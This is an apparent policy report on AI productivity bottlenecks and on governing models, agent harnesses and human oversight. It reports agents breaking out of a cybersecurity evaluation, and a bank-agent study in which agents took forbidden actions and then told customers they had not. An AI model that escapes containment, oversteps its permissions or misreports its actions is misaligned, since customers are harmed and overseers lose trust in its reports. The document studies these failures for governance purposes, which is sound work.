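The usual argument for the premise comes from computer engineering. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a designer of mainframe computers, pointed out that speeding up one part of a program can save no more time than that part takes. The same is true of a job. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, the whole job takes

T = (1 − f) + f/s

of its former time. If AI makes 30% of a job ten times faster, the job takes 0.7 + 0.03, or 73%, of the former time. An infinitely fast AI would only bring this down to 70%.

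swyx uses Amdahl's law to argue that engineers should look for whatever currently holds an AI system back. The essay calls the limit of intelligence "increasingly untrue" now that models have proved the Riemann hypothesis, which leaves cost, missing context and computing capacity as the places to look.

But the law doesn't explain why AI leaves 70% of the job untouched, and the arithmetic is the same whatever the reason. The limit is integration if nobody has given the AI access to the customer database, or intelligence if it had access and kept getting the answers wrong.

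| Change | Time for the whole job |
|---|---|
| AI does 30% of the work ten times faster | 73% |
| The same, but a hundred times faster | 70.3% |
| AI does 60% of the work ten times faster | 46% |
| AI does 30% ten times faster, but checking it takes a tenth of the former time | 83% |

Making AI faster at what it already does saves hardly any more time, whereas doubling the share of the work it can do saves another 27 percentage points. Either a better model or better integration could double that share, so Amdahl's law is a good reason to look for the bottleneck but doesn't show whether it is the model or the integration.

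AI can speed up employees' work without much shortening a process that is mostly waiting. Suppose an insurance claim takes ten days, including three hours of work by employees, and the rest is spent waiting for approvals. If AI cuts the three hours to twenty minutes, the insurer saves most of the labour, but the customer still waits nearly ten days. To shorten the wait, the insurer has to change who approves what, and a better model won't do that on its own.

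### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

The economist Paul David gave the best-known historical example of such a delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power stations began supplying electricity to American and British cities in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

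In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. Manufacturers had to arrange machines around the shafts, often on several floors. Many of the first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts. Larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Manufacturers could then put up lighter single-storey buildings, place machines in the order materials moved through them, and stop one machine without stopping the others. David estimated that the growth in these motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. The gains took a long time partly because it didn't pay to tear down old factories that still worked.

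*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, gives a general explanation for this kind of delay. To use a new technology well, companies invest in training, software and new procedures, which official statistics mostly don't count as output. Suppose 100 employees each produce one unit a day, and for a year ten of them redesign the work instead. Output falls to 90 units a day, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the redesign is valuable. If the new process later yields 120 units a day, measured productivity jumps, and some of the jump is the return on the year of redesign. Plotted over time, productivity dips and then rises in a J shape. The paper estimates that counting the hidden investment that accompanied computer hardware and software would have put the level of American productivity 15.9% above the official figure at the end of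 2017.

Low returns from AI in 2026 are compatible with a J-curve, but also with a technology that never delivers returns, so they are not evidence for the premise. Better evidence would be a difference in returns between companies that have redesigned their work and similar companies that have only bought the tools.

### Adding a tool to an existing job

The strongest field study of generative AI at work, *Generative AI at Work* (2025) by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that sells business software. An assistant built on a version of GPT-3 read their text chats with customers, suggested replies and linked to internal documents. The company introduced it gradually, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with those who didn't have it yet. The assistant raised problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Newer and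 less skilled workers gained most, while the most skilled worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality.

This gain required some integration, since the assistant was trained on the company's own chats, with more weight given to those of its best workers. In a job with short tasks and quick results, that was enough for a moderate gain without a new workflow or a model nearly as good as those of 2026.

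Stanford HAI lists several studies that found gains of 50% in marketing output, 26% for software developers and 14% to 15% for customer-support staff, with smaller gains in work that needs deeper reasoning. These figures measure different things, and an extra marketing text that nobody reads is worth less to a company than an extra solved customer problem.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of giving workers a tool without changing their work. Of 7,137 office workers at 66 companies, some were randomly chosen to get Microsoft's Copilot in their email, meeting and writing programs. In the second half of the six-month experiment, those who used it spent about two hours less a week on email. The researchers detected no change in the number or mix of tasks people did. A worker can answer email faster without anyone else's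 help, but cancelling a weekly meeting requires everyone who attends to agree. These results are what the report's premise predicts, but the experiment had no group whose work was redesigned, so it can't show how much redesign would have added.

### Two trials with experienced programmers

In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they believed it had saved them 20%.

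In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and AI would presumably have helped most on those tasks. Some people refused to take part if it meant working without AI.

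For the returning programmers, the central estimate went from a 19% loss to an 18% gain in about a year, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly. Nobody had redesigned their projects, and models had improved, which favours the rival view that model intelligence was the limit. But coding harnesses such as Claude Code had also spread, and the programmers had had more practice, so the trials don't isolate the effect of the model.

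The first trial also gives reason to be cautious about surveys of AI at work. The programmers misjudged AI's effect on tasks they had just finished by about 40 percentage points, and got its direction wrong. A manager estimating the effect on a whole department is unlikely to do better.

### Redesigning the work

An experiment at Procter & Gamble comes closer to comparing the use of a tool with a redesign of the work. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025), 776 employees worked on real product-development problems, with or without AI, either alone or in pairs of one commercial and one technical specialist. Pairs without AI produced solutions 0.24 standard deviations higher in quality than those of people working alone without AI. The gain over the same baseline was 0.37 for individuals with AI and 0.39 for pairs with AI.

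A company that gave AI to its existing pairs would gain 0.15 standard deviations in quality. If it then let people work alone with AI, it would keep almost all of that gain and need half as many people for each problem. Most of the saving comes from changing how people work, and both steps use the same model. However, the experiment took place in one-day workshops, and over a year of product development two specialists do a good deal for each other besides writing a proposal.

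*Mapping AI into Production* (2026) reports an experiment with 515 startups, in which a randomly selected group received information about how other companies had reorganised production around AI. These firms found 44% more uses for AI than the others and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. This is the best experimental evidence so far that firms benefit less from AI when they don't know where to use it, since both groups could buy the same models. The revenue figure needs caution because a handful of very successful startups can dominate an average. Startups also have few old procedures to replace, so the result is weak evidence about a bank with forty-year-old software, where the obstacles David described would be greatest.

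### Surveys of failed pilots

People who argue that integration is the bottleneck cite surveys more often than experiments. The most famous figure, that 95% of organisations get no return from generative AI, comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from the NANDA project at MIT. The report draws on interviews with people at 52 organisations, 153 survey answers from managers at conferences and a review of some 300 publicly announced projects. None of these is a random sample of companies.

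The 95% also includes organisations that never ran a pilot. According to the report, 60% of organisations had looked into AI systems built for a particular task, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into production, so about a quarter of those that ran a pilot reached production. The report has no comparison group to show whether that rate is poor or ordinary for new business software.

McKinsey's 2025 survey *The State of AI* asked 1,491 people about 25 features of their organisations. Redesigning workflows was the feature most strongly associated with respondents' own estimates of generative AI's effect on profits. Only 21% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that they had fundamentally redesigned any workflows. Redesign may raise profits, but well-managed companies may also be more likely both to redesign workflows and to profit from AI, and a company whose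 pilot went well has more reason to redesign its work around AI. McKinsey, like many of the firms that publish such surveys, sells advice on redesigning workflows.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies are a useful test of the premise because integration should be easiest there. Their agents can read the code and experiment records, and the agents' users understand them unusually well. OpenAI reported in September that its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Attendance fell at the regular sessions that several teams held to help researchers with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them.

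Agents still needed help with longer work. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, as in Amdahl's argument. In its model safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, even though it had automated some parts.

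In its next report, in November, OpenAI counted only tasks that agents finished without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the true improvement may have been larger or smaller.

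Researchers valued the agents. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. When researchers were asked what they would give up to keep the agents, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. That question was hypothetical, so the answers are weak evidence of value, and researchers did not have to pay the $2,400 themselves.

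These rates look much better than Naam's comparison, in which the estimated benchmark horizon of the best models available anywhere was 133 times as long as the tasks that OpenAI's agents managed in practice. When Naam instead compared each company's figures with the estimated horizon for a matching model, the ratio for OpenAI fell by a factor of about four, to 33, and the ratio for Google was 41. Forecasts from AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, were 111 and 114 times too long.

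The required success rate explains more of the gap. Naam uses 80%, which gives a horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI. Yet agents there completed nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, so their horizon at a 50% success rate would be on the order of hours. These figures can both be true if many tasks fail for reasons largely unrelated to their length. If 15% of requests are impossible, because a file is missing or the researcher changes the plan halfway, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If a quarter are impossible, it can never reach 80%, even on one-minute tasks. Naam's essay replies to critics who raised the issue of impossible tasks.

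Estimates of how long tasks take people are another source of error. METR says its two-hour tasks should be understood as taking two hours for a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the software. If OpenAI's estimates assume an employee who knows the code, as seems likely, converting them to newcomers' time would reduce the ratio from 33 to between about 2 and 7.

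OpenAI's agents were still about three times as likely to succeed at checking training runs as at writing the software that runs finished models. That doesn't show that integration caused the gap, because the agents did both jobs in the same company, for similar people and with access to similar systems. The models' abilities probably explain more of the gap than how well OpenAI has connected them, although the code for running models may also be harder to test.

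### AI and GDP in 2026

The measured effect on the whole economy is small. swyx cites estimates from Goldman Sachs and the Federal Reserve that AI will raise GDP by only 0.1% in 2026. Constantin reports that the AI100 panel found no effect in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns and concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way".

The economist Daron Acemoglu showed in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) how large effects on single tasks can add up to so little. The gain in productivity is roughly the share of the economy's work that AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving on that work. Acemoglu took about 20% of work as exposed to AI and assumed that automating 23% of it would pay within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all work. AI would save 27% of the labour cost of those tasks, and since labour is only a little over half of the total cost, the saving in total cost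 is about 14.4%. Then

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or about 0.7% over a whole decade. This is Amdahl's law for a country. The result depends almost entirely on the 4.6%, which rests on early studies of what AI could do and on the cost of computer vision systems. If AI could profitably do 20% of all work at the same saving, the gain would be 2.9%.

Use of agents was also limited. Stanford HAI reports that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025, but that the share using agents was in single digits for nearly every business function. Low use limits how much agents can have raised productivity. It supports the premise if companies are slow to adopt agents that already work, and counts against it if they tried agents and found them too unreliable.

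GDP also leaves out much of what people get from AI without paying for it. Stanford HAI estimates that in early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid. That is over half a percent of American GDP, several times the 0.1% estimate, but the Stanford figure relies on people's judgments of what the tools are worth to them.

### How to tell the two explanations apart

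The rival explanation for low returns is that models still fail at messy work, and that better models would fix this without much reorganisation. METR's November tests partly support this, since models improved quickly on tasks where a program could check the result and did worse on tasks that called for judgment, which are common in offices. But the Kenyan clinicians who ignored most of a tool's valid warnings would have gained little from a more intelligent tool.

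A company could distinguish between the two explanations by changing the model and the process independently. Suppose an insurer's teams settle 100 claims a day without AI and 110 after adding a current model to their existing process. The insurer could then randomly assign teams to the arrangements below, for which each explanation predicts a different pattern of results. The numbers are invented.

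| Arrangement | If integration is the limit | If intelligence is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old process, current model | 110 | 110 |
| Old process, better model | 112 | 140 |
| New process, current model | 150 | 112 |
| New process, better model | 155 | 145 |

The insurer would have to count correctly settled claims, because counting drafts or messages would miss any queue that forms later in the process. It could also learn something without a redesign by comparing companies after a vendor releases a new model, since customers can switch models within days, far faster than they can reorganise. A jump in output at companies that changed nothing else would suggest that the gain came from the model's intelligence. If output rose only at companies that had already redesigned their work, both the new model and the redesign would have been necessary.

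As a cheaper test, the insurer could take 200 claims that an agent got wrong, have an employee supply any missing document or permission, and run the same model again. The share it then gets right roughly measures how much poor integration was holding it back, provided that the employee doesn't reveal the answer and that the model also reruns the claims without help for comparison. A better model could then try the original 200 claims with nothing added.

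The two shares may overlap, because a better model might overcome some integration problems. It might find the missing document by searching an old archive, or read the screen and click the buttons of a program that nobody had connected to the agent.

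## Governance: rules for models, rules for systems and duties of oversight

Most laws on the most advanced AI apply when a company trains a model, and the duties they impose depend on how much computing power the training used or how large the company is. Other companies can then extend what the model does without any training. A bank can connect it to customer accounts, and a software company can put it in a harness that lets it work unsupervised for hours. Neither step changes the model, so laws about models mostly don't cover them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into Hugging Face. This was a failure of the whole system, including the isolation meant to contain them.

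### What triggers each law

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has one set of rules for models and another for systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as *general-purpose* if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A narrow model above that threshold, such as one that only transcribes speech, is exempt. The *provider*, the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

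A stricter tier covers models with *systemic risk*. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this tier. The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

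The Act's rules for *high-risk systems* depend instead on how the AI is used. They cover AI for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that these rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but a July amendment postponed them. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. For at least another year, Europe will therefore have enforceable rules for models but not for most high-risk systems built from them.

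California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a count that includes the developer's own later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. The law mainly concerns catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the trade publication The Paypers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits.

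| Law | Main trigger | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act, models | Training compute and general ability | Documentation; testing and incident reports for systemic risk | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| EU Act, high-risk systems | Use | Risk management, logs, human oversight | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| California SB 53 | Training compute, then revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | January 2026 |
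| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developer | Similar duties, with annual audits from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

SB 53 does not apply to a company that builds harnesses but has never trained a frontier model, regardless of its revenue or how capable its agents are.

### Modifying someone else's model

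A company that trains another company's model further can become the provider of a new model if the extra training significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test in the Commission's guidelines is whether the extra training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

This test can miss further training that makes a model more capable, as with DeepSeek's R1. That training took only about 18% as much compute as pretraining R1's base. DeepSeek did the work itself, so no new provider was involved. An outside company that had done the same would have fallen well short of the one-third threshold, even though R1 can handle longer tasks than V3.

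If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the guidelines set a fixed threshold, which for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. For Grok 4, a third of the original compute is about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations by Epoch's estimate. A company modifying a model that large would face a threshold about fifty times lower if it didn't know the original compute, so modifiers have a good reason to ask for the figure.

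The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will stay below the threshold, and that a modifier who crosses it has to document only the modification. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the duties for such models. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must make sure that a modification below the threshold complies, so the model's documentation could become outdated and no one would clearly have a duty to correct it.

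A new harness needs no training compute, so the one-third test never applies to it, but the Act can still cover its effects in other ways. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the rules for models and for systems both apply to agents, and a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates it as a systemic risk. The Commission can use this power on a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations that turns out to be dangerous with tools. The duties would still fall on the model's provider, which may not have built the harness.

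The July amendment also split supervision. Cooley reports that the Commission's AI Office now has exclusive power over systems built on a model from the same company, with some exceptions such as banking. The AI Office will therefore usually supervise both an OpenAI agent and the OpenAI model it runs on. If a startup builds an agent on the same model, a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. An investigator who suspects that the agent and the model work badly together would then need evidence from both.

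### Compute, company or use

Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, but not its capability. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy, but it is a single number that is easy to check, and regulators can use it to prepare before a model is on sale. Correcting a fault in the model also benefits everyone who builds on it.

Training compute is becoming a worse proxy for capability. By Epoch's central estimates, Grok 4 is above California's threshold and the more capable GPT-5 is below it. Better training methods will keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. The EU's threshold is easier to defend because it creates only a presumption that a model is among the most capable. A provider can contest that presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

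In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the developer. Many risks come from how a company works, including its security and its use of unreleased models, and a rule for the whole company doesn't need rewriting whenever training methods change. It can also cover the harnesses the company builds for its own use. Revenue is a poor measure of danger, though, because a small company can release a powerful model for anyone to download, while a rich one may use AI only for minor tasks such as sorting mail.

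Rules triggered by how a model is used are the most closely tied to ordinary harm. The same model can suggest recipes and reject job applicants, but only the second use can keep someone from getting a job. Rules for that use cover the whole system, including the model, its harness and the people who work with it, so they remain relevant if the company changes the model.

Rules based on use are hard to apply to a general agent because it has no fixed use. Someone who buys an agent for office work can later ask it to rank job applicants. The Commission's draft guidelines, as described by the law firm Arthur Cox, would extend the high-risk rules to linked agents whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. That would stop a company from avoiding the rules by dividing a hiring decision among several agents, each with a harmless-looking task. But a list of uses does little to stop criminals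 from attacking computers with a general agent, because they don't disclose what they use it for.

The three triggers work better together than separately. A compute threshold can identify developers that should notify a regulator, duties on those companies can cover security and internal use, and rules for particular uses can cover the finished system. A very capable general agent from a company that trains no models could still fall outside all three. Covering it would require a trigger based on what the system can do when tested, which is harder to administer than a compute threshold.

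### A safety test covers one model in one harness

If the harness affects how many tasks a model completes, it may also affect how often the model breaks rules. Huyut (2026) tested this in *The Harness Is the Model* by putting four open-weight models in a simulated bank, where each handled 156 cases in each of five harnesses. The bank's 40-section manual combined paraphrased EU rules, such as the 14-day right to withdraw from a consumer loan, with stricter internal rules. The simulation did not block forbidden actions, so any payment the agent requested went through. A case counted as correct only if the agent did everything required and nothing forbidden.

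| Harness | Qwen3.8 Flash Next | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Software looks everything up first, then the model decides | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| Tool loop with the whole manual in the context | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| The same loop, but the model must search for the policy | 82.1% | 87.8% |
| Loop with the manual and a long customer history | 88.5% | 87.8% |
| Loop with the manual and a reviewer | 93.6% | 89.7% |

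Qwen was the most compliant of the four models when a reviewer was added, but the least compliant when it had to search for the policy, a gap of 11.5 points. Compared with the plain loop, adding the reviewer raised its compliance by 3.9 points, and taking the manual out of the context lowered it by 7.6. The search returned only the two sections that shared the most keywords with the query, so a better search might have lowered compliance less. The choice of harness made no detectable difference for DeepSeek V4.1. A test of whether the harness affected the four models differently fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

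The reviewer was a second copy of the same model that had the manual and could block an action before it took effect. Across all four models, it cut the share of cases with a violation from 9.6% to 6.4%, without making the agents refuse more permitted requests. It used about 1.8 times as many input tokens. It did not help with loan withdrawals, where the agents got 66.7% of cases right with or without it. The reviewer probably miscounted days as the agents did, and a few lines of code would count them correctly.

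In 26% of the 287 cases with a violation, the agent took an action and then told the customer it had not. Typically, it cancelled a loan after the deadline and then said it could not cancel the loan because the deadline had passed. A supervisor who read only the conversation would record a correct refusal. The customer's second message, which Huyut scripted, assumed a refusal and may have prompted some of these denials, so the exact share is uncertain.

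The models were of moderate size and ran without extended reasoning, so stronger ones might count days correctly and depend less on the harness. Huyut also cites a study by Gringras that found the harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in scores on safety benchmarks, most of which test answers to questions. The two findings are compatible, because a harness can matter little on average but a great deal for the one model a bank has chosen, particularly when the model can act on accounts.

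Huyut concludes that banks should validate the model and the harness as a pair. Current rules don't clearly require this. US bank supervisors revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026 but excluded generative and agentic AI. Under the EU AI Act, a customer-service agent is not a high-risk system, although credit scoring is on the high-risk list. Ordinary banking and consumer law still applies to what the agent does, so a bank can break the law even if no AI rule required it to test the agent.

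### Disclosing the harness and testing again

Zhang and colleagues argue that scores on long tasks are not comparable unless developers disclose the harness. They accept two kinds of comparison. A *locked-harness* test uses one specified harness for every model, while a *factorial* test varies both the model and the harness, as in their own grid of three models and three harnesses. A locked-harness test costs less and suits a regulator that wants to compare models, but it provides little information about a product with a different harness. A factorial test like Huyut's is more informative, but four models and five harnesses make 20 combinations to test.

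Without a description of the harness, customers cannot judge whether a safety score applies to the product they are offered. A useful disclosure would name the exact version of the model and describe its instructions, its tools and their permissions, how the harness shortens the context, and who or what can block an action. Companies can reasonably object to publishing all this, because competitors could copy the design and attackers could study the filters. They could instead publish a summary and give the full description to regulators and business customers in confidence.

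The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models partly addresses the problem. Companies that sign it agree that when they test models with systemic risk, they will use harnesses and tools that match the expected use. But a model developer can't anticipate every harness that customers will build, so somebody also has to test the finished product.

Whether a high-risk system must be retested after a change depends on whether the change counts as a *substantial modification*. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider can therefore assess some updates in advance. This is sensible for products that change every week, but it gives providers a reason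 to describe future changes as broadly as possible. The Commission was still drafting guidelines on the term in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the European think tank CERRE.

Giving an agent a tool that can make payments should require a new assessment, but rewording its greeting should not. A new model version should also require one, because it can change the agent's behaviour everywhere at once. Deployers, the companies that put a system to use, need to know when the system changes. If a vendor updates the model or routes requests among several models without notice, a bank can't be sure that it is still running what it tested.

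Small tests can miss a real drop in accuracy. Suppose an update lowers the share of cases an agent handles correctly from 92% to 87%. If a bank tests each version on a separate set of 156 cases, it will miss the drop about 70% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the bank would need nearly 600 cases for each version, or fewer if it ran both versions on the same cases. Because software can score such tests automatically, as it did in Huyut's study, a bank could repeat them for every release at modest cost.

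### Human oversight as a legal duty

The EU Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. Providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it safely and remain aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

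The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, and report serious incidents. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them, and people affected by certain decisions have a right to know that the deployer used AI.

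These duties take effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest. They don't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so they would not have covered targeting software like that used in Iran even if a European army had run it.

Article 14 requires that people be able to catch errors, but it does not set a minimum share that they must catch. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command they could have refused. A company could give such reviewers training, a stop button and a warning about automation bias, and they could still miss most dangerous actions.

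### Green's objection

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green raised this problem before the EU adopted the Act. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Reviewers often miss bad advice and sometimes overrule good advice. Green also argued that the policies can therefore do harm. An agency can defend a poor algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and when the algorithm fails, the agency and its supplier can blame that person.

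The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". In an automated system, the person takes the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver.

Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it is only one safeguard. The Act separately requires high-risk systems to be accurate and their providers to manage risks, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after those measures. A named overseer also gives an applicant someone to appeal to, even if the overseer rarely spots errors unprompted. The Act places its duties on providers and deployers, so it does not itself make an employee liable for approving a system's output.

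These replies answer the claim that human oversight is useless, but not Green's point about how organisations behave. An employer can still discipline a reviewer who had eight seconds for each case, and an agency can still cite the reviewer to calm critics. Green wants an agency to first justify using the algorithm at all, and to show with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then accept or reject the plan. This would move the burden of proof from the reviewer to the institution, which chose the system and the workload.

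*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists what a deployer should be able to show: a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, the conditions for intervening, an escalation route, and a record of what happened. A deployer can have all of this on paper while the reviewer approves everything. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works.

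A deployer could test human oversight inexpensively by planting known errors and reporting the share that reviewers caught, the share of correct outputs they overturned and the time they had for each case. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 71% and 87%, which is precise enough to tell good oversight from a formality. The planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones, and reviewers must not know which cases are tests. A regulator could require a higher detection rate where errors could do more harm.

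A test can also show that reviewers make a good system worse. Article 14 still requires human oversight in that case, but it allows different kinds. A deployer might have people investigate complaints, check samples and decide when to switch the system off, rather than approve each decision.

### Who answers for one wrong prescription

Suppose a clinic in the EU uses an AI assistant to check new prescriptions. A software company built the harness around another company's model and connected it to a third company's database of drug interactions. The database times out and returns an empty list. The harness passes the list on without a warning, and the model writes "no known interactions". A doctor approves the prescription, and the patient, who already takes a blood thinner, suffers serious bleeding.

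The harness builder is the most likely to have to pay. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. An assistant that reports a failed search as good news is probably defective. Products already on the market by then fall under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers software.

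The database company could be liable too if its component was defective, for instance because its manual promised an error message after a timeout. The same rule applies to the model developer, but the case against it is weaker because the model drew its bad conclusion from misleading data. The patient would have to show that the model itself was less safe than people are entitled to expect. If several companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide it among themselves.

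The clinic is not the manufacturer, so its liability depends mainly on national medical negligence law. It may be at fault if it ignored earlier timeouts or gave doctors no time to check. If it had replaced the model or switched off a warning, it could count as the manufacturer of the altered product. The clinic or its insurer would usually pay for the doctor's negligence, though the doctor might face professional discipline.

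Under the revised directive, a manufacturer remains liable when a defect and another person's mistake together cause an injury, so the doctor's approval does not reduce the harness builder's liability to the patient. In this kind of case, the law prevents part of the shift in blame that Green describes, but the clinic can still blame the doctor internally.

The AI Act will add duties but no compensation. An assistant of this kind would probably be a high-risk medical device, so the Act's rules for it will apply from August 2028. The harness builder will then be the provider, and the clinic will be the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the harness builder to have written agreements with its model and tool suppliers about the information and technical access it needs. This requirement exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools but not suppliers of general-purpose models.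 A clinic that substantially modifies the assistant becomes its provider, and the July amendment obliges the original provider to disclose known failures and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid that last duty by clearly stating that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one.

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides duties among such companies partly by who has control and who can foresee the harm. Both principles point to the harness builder here, because it could easily have replaced the empty list after a timeout with an error message, and it knew what the list was for.

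If the assistant had wrongly caused a bank to refuse a loan, the customer could not claim under the product liability rules, which don't cover purely financial losses. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but later withdrew it, so such cases fall under data protection law, discrimination law and national rules on contracts and negligence.

In the United States, the patient would rely on state negligence and product liability law. SB 53 concerns catastrophes and gives injured patients no claim for damages. Courts are still deciding how far suppliers are liable for their customers' decisions. One federal court let a job applicant sue Workday, which sells software for screening applicants, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. Deployers have had little success blaming the software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate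 a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

### Logs, identification and standards for agents

The patient's case depends on whether anyone can reconstruct what happened. The conversation shows only that the assistant found no interactions. A log of tool calls would show the timeout, the empty list, the versions of the model and harness, and how long the doctor looked at the result. Huyut's agents denied their own actions, which is another reason for auditors to read the log as well as the messages.

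Deployers of high-risk systems must keep automatic logs for at least six months, but only if they control the logs. When a harness runs on a vendor's servers, a clinic using it may have no copy unless its contract provides for one. Under the revised directive, a patient has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and the manufacturer's identity, so a company could lawfully delete the decisive record before anyone brings a claim. Keeping logs longer would help injured people, but the logs also contain private medical details that could be stolen.

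Since 2 August 2026, providers in the EU have had to design interactive systems so that people know they are talking to AI, unless this is already obvious. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, the notice must appear at the start of the first interaction, and the rule does not cover agents that communicate only with other machines.

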